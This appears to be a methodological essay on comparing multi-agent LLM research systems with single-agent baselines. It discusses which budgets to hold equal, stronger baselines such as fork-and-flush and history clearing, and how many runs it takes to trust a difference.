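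The partial result in the table makes it less likely that the single loop would stall on its own champion, but doesn't rule it out. The loop was continuing an existing run, and its champion after fifty experiments scored 0.9790, which left more room for improvement than 0.9777. The loop's final program, at 0.9773, would be a fairer starting point because it differs from the team's champion by less than the seed noise.

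All four combinations of system and starting program should begin with new sessions, and both starting programs should be scored several times on the same machine. Each program should come with a list of its builder's failures, in the same format. Repeating the experiment without the lists would show whether the program or the list was responsible for any advantage a system had when starting from its own program.

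This would not take much GPU time. A hundred five-minute experiments take a little over eight hours of training, so three runs of each combination would take 100 hours on one H100. The results would still depend on two particular programs, so a larger version would use several champions from each system. The team's three repeats already provide some champions, but the single loop would have to run again from the original program to produce more.

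## Which budget should be held equal?

The right budget depends on the question. To learn whether a team chooses better experiments than a lone agent, researchers should give both the same number of experiments of the same length. To decide which system to pay for, they should give both the same amount of money, including the cost of running their language models. A team that wins with equal experiments can still lose with equal money.

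Time, model calls and money can increase by different amounts even when a multi-agent system is small. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) describes a team of agents that answers questions about medical test results. Compared with a single agent, the team took 1.31 times as long, made 1.70 times as many language model calls and cost 2.02 times as much. Time rose the least because some agents worked simultaneously. If both had the same amount of time, the team would still cost about 1.5 times as much.

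### What each budget measures

| Budget held equal | Question it answers | Side it usually favours |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | How much does a system improve in one pass through its own procedure? | Whichever does more in a round, usually the team |
| Experiments | Which system chooses better experiments? | The team, because discussion is free |
| Processor time | Which system makes better use of the GPUs? | The team, for the same reason |
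| Tokens | Which system makes better use of its thinking? | The single agent, which has no messages to write or read |
| Money | Which system gives the better result for a given sum? | The single agent if experiments are cheap, neither if they are expensive |
| Elapsed time | Which system gets there first? | The team, if it has more GPUs or its agents can think at the same time |

The designer of a system decides how much work a round contains, so two systems can do very different amounts of work in the same number of rounds. The same is true of steps and iterations. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared several ways to arrange agents under the same step limits, but the arrangements made different numbers of model calls and used different numbers of tokens.

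Counting experiments is more informative, provided that each one trains for the same time. Holding the count equal also gives both systems the same number of chances at a lucky score. Akhbari calls the penalty for such luck an "overfitting tax". The more candidates a search ranks, the more likely it is that the winner's score overstates its quality. A team that runs three times as many experiments therefore tests more ideas but also has more chances at a lucky score. The comparison needs a rule for whether crashes and repeats count. When AutoScientists retrains a program to confirm a small gain, the second run takes as much GPU time as testing a new idea.

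A budget measured in processor time counts every run, including crashed and repeated ones, by how long it takes. But a lab that rents a GPU also pays while the GPU is idle during an agent's reasoning, so it matters whether the budget counts only training time or all the time the GPU is reserved.

A token budget counts the discussion between agents, but a simple total doesn't reflect the large differences in price between types of token. Providers keep recently read text in a cache and charge less when the model reads it again. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) lists the prices for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A million tokens cost $15 if the model writes them, $3 if it reads them without the cache and $0.30 if it reads them from the cache.

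The token total for a whole run can also mislead, because a system that uses more tokens overall may need fewer to reach a given score. On several tasks, the research system *AIM* (2026) wrote more tokens per run than its strongest rival, ScientistOne, but on nine out of ten tasks it needed fewer tokens to reach ScientistOne's best score.

A budget in dollars covers both GPU time and tokens, but the result of the comparison depends on how expensive the experiments are. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day research campaign that cost about $11,800, with GPUs at $3.49 an hour. The agents' thinking accounted for 9% of the bill, so doubling it would have raised the total by 9%. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a search for new porous materials in which the scientific calculations took under five minutes. The language models cost $11.44, which was essentially the whole bill, so a team of agents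 that used twice as many tokens would have nearly doubled it.

Elapsed time includes thinking, training and waiting. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a set of medical research tasks, gives each of four research agents twelve hours per run on identical machines. Even to apply this simple rule, the researchers had to raise one agent's built-in limit on iterations and divide the twelve hours among another agent's stages. When machines are not identical, elapsed time favours the system with more of them. Wang and colleagues use agent-hours, which at least count the time of each extra agent in a team.

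### Searching under a budget

Akhbari states the problem in a form that covers all of these budgets. A trajectory, $\tau$, is the full record of one run, including every experiment and message. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions:

$$\kappa(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \kappa(u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the action at step $t$, $\kappa(u_t)$ is what that action costs, and $H$ is the number of steps. A system $\mathcal{M}$ that works on a task $x$ can produce many trajectories, and the budget $B$ rules out the ones that cost too much. The set that remains is

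$$\mathcal{T}_B(x;\mathcal{M}) = \{\tau : \kappa(\tau) \le B,\; P_{\mathcal{M}}(\tau \mid x) > 0\}$$

where $P_{\mathcal{M}}(\tau \mid x)$ is the probability that the system produces trajectory $\tau$. The system tries to return the result $y$ of the best trajectory it can afford:

$$y^* \approx y\Big(\arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_B(x;\mathcal{M})} \omega(e(\tau))\Big)$$

The evaluator $e$ scores the trajectory, and $\omega$ combines the scores into one number if there are several. On Karpathy's task, this number would be val_bpb with its sign reversed, because a lower val_bpb is better. The result is approximate because no system can try every trajectory.

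Choosing a budget means choosing $\kappa$, and most choices assign zero to some actions. If only experiments count, a team can exchange messages about each proposal for as long as it likes. If only tokens count, a system can use a week of GPU time to train each candidate. Two systems can therefore have the same $B$ while one uses far more of whatever doesn't count.

Akhbari lists the budgets of ten research systems, in units that include GPU-hours, simulation runs, iterations, tokens and dollars. Some systems have more than one limit. Glia, a pair of agents that designs scheduling rules for AI servers, may use 15 simulation runs and about $30 per problem. One agent only asks questions and gives advice, which uses no simulation runs, but the dollar limit should still restrict how much advice it gives.

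### Equal rounds are not equal compute

Shen and colleagues compared their three systems after equal numbers of rounds. They used a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, so candidates from the same round had to train one after another. At 300 seconds per candidate, fifty rounds take the single agent a little over four hours of training. The system they call subagents, which has a coordinator and three workers, needs about 12.5 hours for the same number of rounds if every candidate trains to the end.

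Merging adds a few more candidates, but only in rounds where at least two workers beat the champion. The subagents made seven improvements in fifty rounds at this setting, so at most seven rounds can have included a merge. The total is therefore between 150 and 157 candidates, about three times as many as the single agent. Matching training time would mean comparing the single agent after fifty rounds with the subagents after about sixteen. The single agent's progress levelled off early, so it might still have been behind at equal training time, but we can't tell from a comparison by rounds.

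Changing the unit may also change the ranking of the two multi-agent designs. The team of experts made three improvements in its fifty rounds, while the subagents made seven. But the team normally trains only one candidate a round, so about 6% of its candidates were improvements, compared with less than 5% for the subagents. These percentages are based on very few improvements. The comparison may also be unfair to the subagents, because improvements are easier to find early and their first fifty candidates may have done better than the rest. Still, the subagents' higher count is not good evidence that they search more efficiently.

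A budget of rounds also penalises the single agent for mistakes that use no training time, such as an edit that is in the wrong format or fails the check before training. The single agent then loses its only attempt of the round, whereas if one subagent makes the same mistake, two others can carry on. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent had many failures. Under a budget of training time, it could have tried again after mistakes of this kind.

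The time budget doesn't count time spent on language-model calls, checks or debugging, so the experts' six-turn discussions don't use any of it. The systems also use different models. The single agent has only GLM-4.6V, while the subagents' coordinator and the engineer agent that repairs the experts' crashed programs use GLM-4.7.

Shen and colleagues attribute the experts' slow start to these discussions, which they say leave time for fewer training runs. This can't be the reason, because their budget excludes discussion and every system gets the same number of rounds, so the experts train about as many candidates as the single agent however long they talk.

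The paper also concludes that a team of experts can carry out complex redesigns "given extended compute budgets". The extended budget is the 600-second setting, which lengthens each candidate's training but not the search, so the experiment provides no evidence that the experts would overtake the subagents in a search with more candidates. At most, it can show whether the ranking depends on how long each candidate trains.

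The experts made complex changes in the shorter setting too. At 300 seconds, one edit changed the attention pattern, the learning-rate schedule and the size of an embedding table. At 600 seconds, they again combined several changes in one edit. Testing whether the experts benefit from a longer search would mean holding training at 300 seconds and letting each system continue to, say, 200 candidates.

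### What the AutoScientists team spent

Gao and colleagues avoid the problem with rounds by matching experimental compute. They report token use separately, for the biomedical tasks but not for Karpathy's task. The table shows millions of tokens used on two of the imaging tasks, excluding uncached input, which was negligible.

| Task | System | Written by the model | Stored in cache | Read from cache | Cost |
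|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer in tissue images | Single loop | 0.4 | 0.8 | 100.0 | $40.1 |
| Detecting cancer in tissue images | Team | 0.8 | 19.6 | 232.4 | $199.6 |
| Predicting lung-function decline | Single loop | 4.8 | 5.9 | 535.7 | $267.9 |
| Predicting lung-function decline | Team | 5.7 | 32.8 | 738.3 | $503.9 |

On the tissue images, the team used 2.5 times as many tokens as the single loop but cost five times as much. On the lung task, it used 1.4 times as many and cost 1.9 times as much. The cost rose faster than the number of tokens mainly because the team stored much more text in the cache. Storing text costs about $6 per million tokens at the rate implied by these totals, compared with $0.30 for rereading it. The team probably stored more because each AutoScientists agent starts a new session on every turn and has to read the shared files again, while a lone agent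 can continue in the same session.

GPU time, the matched resource, was the smaller part of the team's bill. The sixteen H100 hours allowed for each of these tasks would cost at most $56 at the rate in *Athanor*. The team's language models cost almost four times that on the first task and nine times on the second. This extra spending improved the results very little. The team scored 0.99834 rather than 0.99832 on the tissue images, and reached the 14th percentile instead of the 10th on the lung task.

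Training for the fifty experiments on Karpathy's task would cost only about $15 at the same rate. The language models could easily cost more, so comparing the systems by total cost might give a different winner than comparing them by number of experiments.

Gao and colleagues also measured how long the team takes per experiment on Karpathy's task with different numbers of GPUs. The last two columns follow from their measurements.

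| GPUs | Minutes per experiment | Experiments completed in four hours | GPU-minutes reserved per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 24 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 37 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 54 | 17.6 |

Because each experiment trains for only five minutes, a single GPU spends almost half of its time on something other than training, mostly waiting for the agents. With four GPUs, that share is more than 70%. Compared with one GPU, four let the team run more than twice as many experiments in the same elapsed time, but only a little over half as many for the same total reserved GPU time.

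Better software could reduce this waste. In the *Athanor* campaign, GPUs spent less than 1% of their time waiting for an agent, although its experiments were also much larger. Gao and colleagues suggest letting each GPU take the next proposal as soon as it is free.

The AutoScientists records are somewhat inconsistent about speed. Repeat 1 completed 75 experiments in about 6.4 hours, or 5.1 minutes each, and its summary lists a single H100. One GPU could sustain that pace only if it almost never waited for the agents. Either the run used more GPUs than the summary lists, or the 6.4 hours exclude much of the agents' thinking time. Anyone comparing systems by elapsed time would have to resolve this first.

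### Equal thinking tokens on question answering

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) instead gave both kinds of system the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates while it reasons, excluding the prompt and the final answer. The systems answered questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the architect of a particular bridge was born. They ran no experiments.

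The single agent could use the whole allowance for one chain of reasoning, while a team had to divide it among its agents. In the simplest team, a planner broke the question into steps, workers solved them in order, and another agent combined their results. In the other four designs, the agents solved parts of the question in parallel, took on different roles, debated, or answered independently before a judge chose one of the answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over four language models and two sets of questions.

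| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Step-by-step team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the models can barely reason. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had a higher average than any of the five teams, but its lead over the debaters shrank from three points at 1,000 tokens to 0.6 at 10,000. When Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the harder set of questions, the debaters were ahead at every budget, although above 100 tokens their leads were within the statistical uncertainty.

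The token allowance was a maximum, and the single agent often used far less. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and an allowance of 1,000 tokens, the step-by-step team produced about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent but was still less accurate on the harder questions. Equal budgets therefore didn't lead to equal token use, but the difference favoured the team.

Tran and Kiela explain their result with a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that agents in a team pass to one another. The team produces the messages from the same material, so $M = g(C)$ for some process $g$. The data processing inequality then gives

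$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarising a text can lose information about the answer but can't add any. It follows that the lowest achievable error rate is at least as good with the full material:

$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$$

The proof is short. Anyone who has $C$ could write the messages themselves and then answer exactly as the team would.

The argument assumes that nothing from outside $C$ enters the messages. It also assumes that the single agent makes the best possible use of everything it reads, but real models overlook things, especially in long or confusing texts. Finally, an agent with the full text could in principle reproduce the team's reasoning, but the argument ignores the tokens this would take.

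Tran and Kiela corrupted the text to see what happens when a model can't use its material well. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the step-by-step team was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. When they deleted tokens instead, the single agent was slightly ahead even at the highest level, and it also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. So a team can help when the text is badly corrupted, but not in every case where the text is difficult.

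These results may not carry over to research loops, because experiments produce information that was not in $C$. If a team and a single agent choose different experiments, each learns something the other doesn't know, and the inequality no longer applies. It still applies at a single moment, because an agent that reads a whole experiment log has at least as much information as one that reads a summary. But we can't use it to predict which of them will choose the more useful experiment next.

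A research loop may also make better use of the variety of ideas a team produces. On the questions that only the step-by-step team got right with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. On other questions, this breadth led the team away from the answer, and in 23 cases it mentioned the correct answer in its reasoning but gave a different one. A research loop can test several ideas and keep the best, so it is less likely to lose a good one, though each test uses part of the budget.

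*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite, even for question answering. Llama 3.1 70B answered a thousand questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The study matched methods by estimated computing time, including the time needed to read the model's weights from memory. A single reasoned answer was right 64.3% of the time. With up to about twenty times as much computing, a vote among ten independent answers reached 68.7% and a debate among four agents reached 70.0%. Mixture-of-agents, in which copies of the model answer separately and then combine their answers over several layers, did best at 71.4%.

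The debaters' 1.3-point lead over voting could easily be chance, since a score based on a thousand questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 2.7-point lead for mixture-of-agents is more convincing, but it may be a little too high because Wunderlich and colleagues report the best setting of each method. Mixture-of-agents has more chances to score well because it has two numbers to adjust, while voting has one.

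The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Wunderlich and colleagues treat a vote among independent answers as the single-agent method, while Tran and Kiela count a similar design as a team with a judge. Tran and Kiela's debaters also beat that design at every budget up to 5,000 tokens and tied with it at 10,000. The main difference is that Tran and Kiela compare teams with a single agent that can use its whole budget on one continuous chain of reasoning. The closest method in Wunderlich and colleagues' study, in which a model repeatedly revises its own answer, did worse than answering once. Llama 3.1 is also an older model that was not trained for long reasoning.

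### One comparison under three budgets

The figures in this example are invented. A team with four GPUs completes an experiment every 4 minutes, and a single loop with one GPU completes one every 8 minutes. A GPU costs $3.75 an hour whether it is training or waiting, so each experiment costs the team $1.00 in GPU time and the single loop $0.50. The team also spends $3.00 per experiment on language models, and the single loop spends $0.70. In total, each experiment costs the team $4.00 and the single loop $1.20.

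| Equal budget | Single loop (invented) | Team (invented) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 experiments | 50 experiments, val_bpb 0.979 | 50 experiments, val_bpb 0.978 | Team, by 0.001 |
| $120 | 100 experiments, val_bpb 0.977 | 30 experiments, val_bpb 0.980 | Single loop, by 0.003 |
| 4 hours | 30 experiments, val_bpb 0.982 | 60 experiments, val_bpb 0.977 | Team, by 0.005 |

The team makes better use of its experiments, since it leads after each system has run thirty and again after fifty. It loses when spending is equal because $120 pays for only thirty of its experiments. Its largest lead, after four hours, depends partly on having four GPUs while the single loop has one. A lab with four GPUs could instead run four single loops in parallel and keep the best result.

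## How strong should the single-agent baseline be?

A team of agents should be compared with the strongest system possible on the same budget without communication between agents. Karpathy's plain loop is often weaker than that. A lone agent in one long session tends to keep refining its early ideas, and simple remedies, such as clearing its chat history from time to time, can raise its score considerably for the same money. If a team has beaten only the plain loop, it may have won because of a flaw in the loop that a lab could have fixed more cheaply.

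### How a lone agent gets stuck

In the first phase of Safdar and Saadeldin's project, nine of the agent's first 13 ideas improved the network, but only six of the next 29 did. Near the end of the project, the agent recognised this kind of problem and repeatedly wrote that it should try a fundamentally different kind of operation, but then proposed another variation on the same component.

Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the keep-or-discard rule. With a single champion, an agent can't return to an earlier program or combine two changes that failed separately but might work together. Some of the caution seems to come from the agent itself, though. After a bold idea failed, it made safe proposals for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt.

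Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, measured how a single agent's work changes during a long session. On a programming-contest problem, the agent's edits shrank from around 100 lines to only a few by the time it had spent four dollars. On another task, the agent had to reduce the number of clock cycles a program needs on a simulated processor. It produced no new program in 532 of 763 turns, and these turns used two-thirds of the money. In nearly all of them, it read at most one file, changed nothing and declared that it had reached a plateau. One agent called 1,710 cycles "the practical limit" but later reached 1,644, and a team reached 1,077. Giving both systems the same budget in dollars is a weak test if the single agent spends most of its share on turns that produce no new program.

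Cai and colleagues studied where runs get stuck by comparing programs from the eight runs that ended with scores between 68.3 and 100. A language model first rewrote each program as a description of its method, so that similar coding style would not count as similarity. It then judged which programs took the most similar approaches within each of thousands of sets of three. A map based on these judgements shows the eight runs settling into five regions, the idea basins, and mostly staying there. The map correctly predicted 85% of the judgements held back to test it, compared with 50% for guessing.

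Not every task has clear basins. On a problem about scheduling jobs on machines, they overlapped and the runs moved freely between them.

### Greedy search against more complex strategies

One way to strengthen the single-agent baseline is to replace keep-or-discard with a better search strategy. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared six strategies on 18 machine-learning tasks, such as making a network forget particular data or training one under a privacy guarantee. They ran each strategy three times on each task, for 100 steps per run, and used GPT-5.4 throughout.

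A step is one run of the task's validation command. Calls to the language model don't count as steps, so a strategy can use more reasoning before each experiment without using up steps. An experiment that crashes still counts as a step.

All six strategies used the same code editor, which makes one language-model call per edit, and the same software for running experiments. Research agents normally come with their own tools, which can distort a comparison. A system whose editor breaks the code less often gets usable scores from more of its hundred steps, so it can win without choosing better experiments. However, sharing tools means some agents lose features they normally rely on. For example, the benchmark's greedy loop keeps no lasting record except its champion, while Karpathy's agent works in one continuous session and can look back at what it has tried.

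The benchmark scores each run's best program on test data that the agent never saw:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r - s}{|b - w|}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the program's result, $s$ is the result of the program the agent started from, and $b$ and $w$ are the best and worst possible results. Raising accuracy from 45% to 73% would score 0.28. For measures where lower is better, the numerator changes sign.

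The table gives the average scores, including those of AdaptiveSearch, a seventh strategy that Zou and colleagues designed after seeing the others' results. The last two columns split the tasks by how easily the six original agents found improvements.

| Strategy | How it searches | All 18 tasks | Nine easier to improve | Nine harder to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy until progress stalls, then up to three branches | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
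| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal of past experiments | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy keep-or-discard loop | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | Tree search that improves the best program or repairs a broken one | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution of a population of programs | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| AI Scientist v1 | A separate chain of experiments for each idea | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
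| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising and little-explored branches | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

The greedy loop can only build on its best program so far, while a tree search can also return to earlier programs and develop them in different directions. The best tree search scored 0.193, and the greedy loop scored 0.192. Three of the tasks have no worst possible result, so their scores are on a different scale from the rest. Without those three, both strategies score 0.16.

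The tie might not hold at another budget. On average, the greedy loop found its first improvement at step 9 and the tree search at step 16, and the tree search made more of its progress in the second half of the run. With fewer steps, the greedy loop would probably have been ahead. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reversals among three evolutionary search strategies. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single starting attempt was the best with forty.

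Zou and colleagues attribute the tie to differences between tasks. A greedy loop does well when many small changes help, because it can make one after another without spending steps on uncertain directions. It stalls when few changes help, and a search that keeps several candidate programs is then more likely to find an improvement. The table fits this explanation, since the greedy loop ranks first on the easier tasks and sixth of seven on the harder ones.

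But nearly all of the tree search's lead on the harder tasks comes from two of them, recognising digits whose colours are misleading and learning image features without labels. On the remaining seven, the two strategies have almost the same average. The division into easier and harder tasks also comes from the agents' own results, so a lab facing a new task can't know in advance which kind it has.

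AdaptiveSearch can be used without knowing in advance whether a task needs branching. It starts as a greedy loop and, if the score has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps, divides the remaining steps among up to three branches. These start from the best programs so far, and the first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from the others. AdaptiveSearch scores almost as high as the greedy loop on the easier tasks and twice as high on the harder ones.

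The strategy's lead over the others may be somewhat overstated, because part of its guidance uses measurements from the earlier 324 runs on the same tasks. Even so, it is a small change to a single agent. It might do better if it could switch sooner, since it can't leave the greedy phase until it has used half the budget.

### Forking the agent and clearing its history

Detecting a stall is harder than it sounds. Cai and colleagues first tried to intervene whenever progress stopped, but 15 of 25 runs used up their budgets before the trigger fired, partly because tiny improvements kept resetting the clock. Their final method, fork-and-flush, follows a fixed schedule:

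1. Four agents start with empty workspaces, and each spends about 6% of the total budget. The agent with the best score becomes the leader.
2. The leader continues alone until the run has used a third of its budget.
3. The system makes four copies of the leader's files and starts an agent on each, with an empty chat history. Each agent spends another 6% or so. The best one becomes the new leader, and the system discards the other three.
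4. The new leader continues alone. After two-thirds of the budget, the system repeats step 3, and the last leader spends whatever is left.

A flush clears the agent's conversation but keeps its workspace, so the new agent can read all the code but not the reasoning that led to it. Agent software usually summarises long conversations, but Cai and colleagues found that this was not enough to get runs out of their basins.

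A single run does worse on average than the multi-agent system, even though it can put its whole budget into one line of work. The multi-agent system spends about 72% of its budget on four-way branches and discards three-quarters of that work, so the agents whose work leads to the final program use only about 46% of the budget in total.

| Method | Average over 13 tasks | Average over 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
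| Single run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.54 | Not reported |
| Clearing only | Not tested | 0.55 |
| Forking only | Not tested | 0.57 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 | 0.71 |

For each task, 0 is the worst run and 1 the best. The two columns use different sets of runs to define that scale, so the 0.54 for best-of-4 can't be compared directly with the 0.55 for clearing.

Best-of-4 gained little over a single run, because each of its four attempts had only a quarter of the budget. On a contest problem about drawing rectangles on a grid, it averaged 20.7, worse than the single run's 23.7, while fork-and-flush averaged 57.5. Fork-and-flush can try several directions and then keep building on the best one, whereas each best-of-4 attempt starts from nothing.

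Forking and clearing each raised the average over the 11 tasks by about 0.1, and together they raised it by 0.26. The combination mattered most on the rectangle problem, where neither change did much alone. On another contest problem, clearing without forking scored 160.8, above the full method's 129.7.

A simpler remedy would be to tell the agent to try something different. In each later round of fork-and-flush, two of the four branches were told to take a fundamentally different approach. Those branches won 46% of 178 rounds, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The instruction made no measurable difference to agents that had already lost their chat history, though it might still help an agent that keeps it.

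Fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was a code-breaking task with 200 puzzles, where a single run solved 155 on average, fork-and-flush solved 145, and best-of-4 solved 141. Some problems seem to benefit from one long uninterrupted run, so a single run can occasionally be the strongest baseline.

The budgets were equal only in language model spending. They excluded the agents' own calculations and training runs, even though these took up most of the elapsed time. On Karpathy's task, fork-and-flush would also need a limit on GPU time for a fair comparison with a team.

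### Teams benefit from clearing too

Tan and colleagues clear the conversation along with the files and scores of all earlier attempts, and keep only the best program. To test the effect, they took three systems that had stopped improving on the rectangle problem and gave each agent 30 more proposals, either in its old session or after clearing. The last column is calculated from their average gains.

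| System | Score when stalled | Gain if it continues | Gain after clearing | Approximate score after clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 880,753 | 1.6% for $6.66 | 4.5% for $3.44 | 920,000 |
| Four independent agents | 984,380 | 1.9% for $27.51 | 7.0% for $13.97 | 1,053,000 |
| Team of four | 951,931 | 1.4% for $24.67 | 9.2% for $15.32 | 1,040,000 |

Without history clearing, the team was as stuck as the single agent. Clearing the agents' long history helped all three systems and roughly halved the cost, because the agents no longer had to reread it before every proposal.

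Tan and colleagues conclude that clearing works best with a team, which had the largest percentage gain. But the team started from a lower score than the independent agents. After clearing, the independent agents still had the higher average score, and they had spent slightly less. The experiment had three repeats and the gains varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that clearing helps, but not that communication does.

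Their results on Karpathy's task are more favourable to teams. With $20 of language-model spending, a lone agent and four independent agents both averaged a val_bpb of 0.980 over three runs, while a team that cleared its history three times reached 0.961. The comparison lacks a lone agent that also clears its history. Clearing can't explain the whole difference, because the team had reached 0.975 before its first clearing, with only part of its money spent. But most of the remaining improvement came right after that clearing.

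GPU time may also have contributed. The $20 covers only the language model, and clearing makes proposals cheaper, so the team may have run more five-minute experiments than the systems it was compared with.

These results also suggest that the single loop in Gao and colleagues' comparison might have done better with regular fresh sessions. Each AutoScientists agent starts a new session on every turn, so the team already had something close to regular clearing. The single loop's fruitless adjustments to the team's champion resemble what agents do late in a long session.

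*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) builds a single agent along these lines. When the agent stalls, or when its history becomes too expensive to reread, it records what it has learned and a fresh agent takes over. The fresh agent can search a database of past ideas and programs, for example for the best program for each idea, instead of reading the whole record. On the simulated-processor task, this agent reached 1,016 cycles for $25. The best of four other search systems was still at 1,098 cycles after spending $118 with the same language model.

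Farahbakhsh and colleagues also compared one such agent with a sharing team, made up of four such agents that shared the database. Over five runs each on a task about scheduling database transactions, the team found good solutions in less wall-clock time, but there was no clear difference at equal spending on language models. This is only one task with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but it is the kind of result we would expect if teams mostly make up for the weaknesses of a plain loop.

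### Whether independent branches count as a team

Fork-and-flush can reasonably be called a single-agent method, even though it runs up to four agents at once, because the agents in a round can't see each other's results. When the round ends, all of the next agents receive the winner's files, and whatever the other agents learned is lost.

That makes fork-and-flush closer to a repeated best-of-4 than to a team, whose members by definition exchange results or proposals while they work. Fork-and-flush and AutoScientists both build on the best program so far, but the agents in AutoScientists don't have to wait for the end of a round to learn from one another.

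These differences make fork-and-flush a useful baseline. It offers several attempts, selection of the best and fresh starts, without communication between agents. If a team can't beat it with the same compute, the lab doesn't need the forum or the shared log. If the team does beat it, the lead is more likely to come from what the agents tell each other.

The four branches of fork-and-flush don't depend on each other, so one machine could run them in turn and get the same result later. A team can't separate its agents like this without losing the exchange of results. A lab deciding whether to buy one GPU or four may still prefer to count fork-and-flush as multi-agent, because its branches can run in parallel.

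### The opponents a team should face

Some baselines are simpler than any of these. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, with two basic methods on nine problems at $20 each. Sampling programs independently from a language model matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A sequential method, which shows the model earlier programs before it writes the next, matched or beat it on six.

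Ordinary parameter tuning can also replace some of an agent's work. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) describes taking one program from the middle of a search and letting a standard optimisation method adjust its numerical settings. On mathematical problems, this often matched or beat the final result of the whole search. The same test would be informative on Karpathy's task, where at least three of the team's six later improvements to its champion changed numbers in the code. However, each trial there takes five GPU-minutes, so tuning would be less compute-efficient.

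The table lists the baselines in roughly increasing order of how much they rule out. Each should have the same language model, tools and total budget as the multi-agent system.

| Opponent | What a team shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| Plain loop in one session | The team is better than the usual starting point, for whatever reason |
| Parameter tuning of an earlier program | The team found more than better numerical settings |
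| Best-of-N | The lead is not just the benefit of several attempts |
| One agent with the team's acceptance test, checklists and record of failures | The lead does not come only from rules that one agent could follow |
| The same agent with regular fresh sessions, or a change of strategy when it stalls | The team does more than prevent an agent from getting stuck |
| Fork-and-flush with the team's rules | Exchanging results during the work adds something to selection and fresh starts |
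| The team's own agents with their communication cut | Communication helps this particular team |

Gao and colleagues' test with independent agents is of the last kind. It isolates the effect of communication most cleanly, but it can make a team look better than it is if the agents are badly suited to working alone. Fork-and-flush is a better test of whether the team is worth building, because it was designed to work without communication.

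In a best-of-N baseline, four short runs may all end before they reach the difficult part of a problem, while a much larger N raises separate questions about how gains grow with compute. Oved and colleagues found that the best way to split a budget between more attempts and longer ones depends on the task, the strategy and the size of the budget. The person running the comparison should therefore use other tasks to choose N and the timing of any fresh starts. Trying many settings on the test task and reporting the best result would give the single agent extra attempts that the multi-agent system did not have.

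Failed runs also have to count for both the single agent and the multi-agent system. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) warns that agents often produce no result and that researchers commonly average only the successful runs. Leaving out failures would make a system that fails in one run out of five look stronger than it is, whether it is a single agent or a team. The same study found that a few deliberately simple changes recovered substantial performance from the same language model. A lab that has spent months improving its multi-agent system should spend at least a few days making such changes to the single-agent baseline.

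## How many runs does it take to trust a difference?

After fifty experiments, the AutoScientists team led the single loop by 0.0013 val_bpb. Confirming a gap that small would take about ten complete runs of each system, and the main comparison has one of each. A large gap needs far fewer runs, and three per system were enough on the protein problem.

### Seed noise and run-to-run variation

Seed noise matters for claims about programs, such as whether a wider network beats a narrow one. Claims about systems have to allow for variation between runs of the whole search, because each time the search is repeated, the agents propose different changes in a different order and finish with a different program. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating such systems, summarizes this as "One run is one draw." Training one final program a hundred times would measure that program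 very accurately but would not show what the system would find in another run.

Gao and colleagues estimated the seed noise from five retrained programs, which gave a standard deviation of 0.0007. Seven pairs of repeated scores from one of the team's runs gave a higher estimate, 0.0010. The final scores of the three repeat runs also had a standard deviation of 0.0010.

Gao and colleagues treat a difference as larger than noise if it exceeds twice the seed noise, which they put at about 0.0015. The team's lead of 0.0013 is too small to pass this test. The test is also too lenient to support a claim about systems, because it ignores variation between searches.

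### The number of runs

Suppose the team and the single loop are equally good, and the results of each vary with a standard deviation of 0.0010. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.0010^2 + 0.0010^2} \approx 0.0014$$

A gap of 0.0013 is less than one standard deviation. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much in about 36% of such comparisons.

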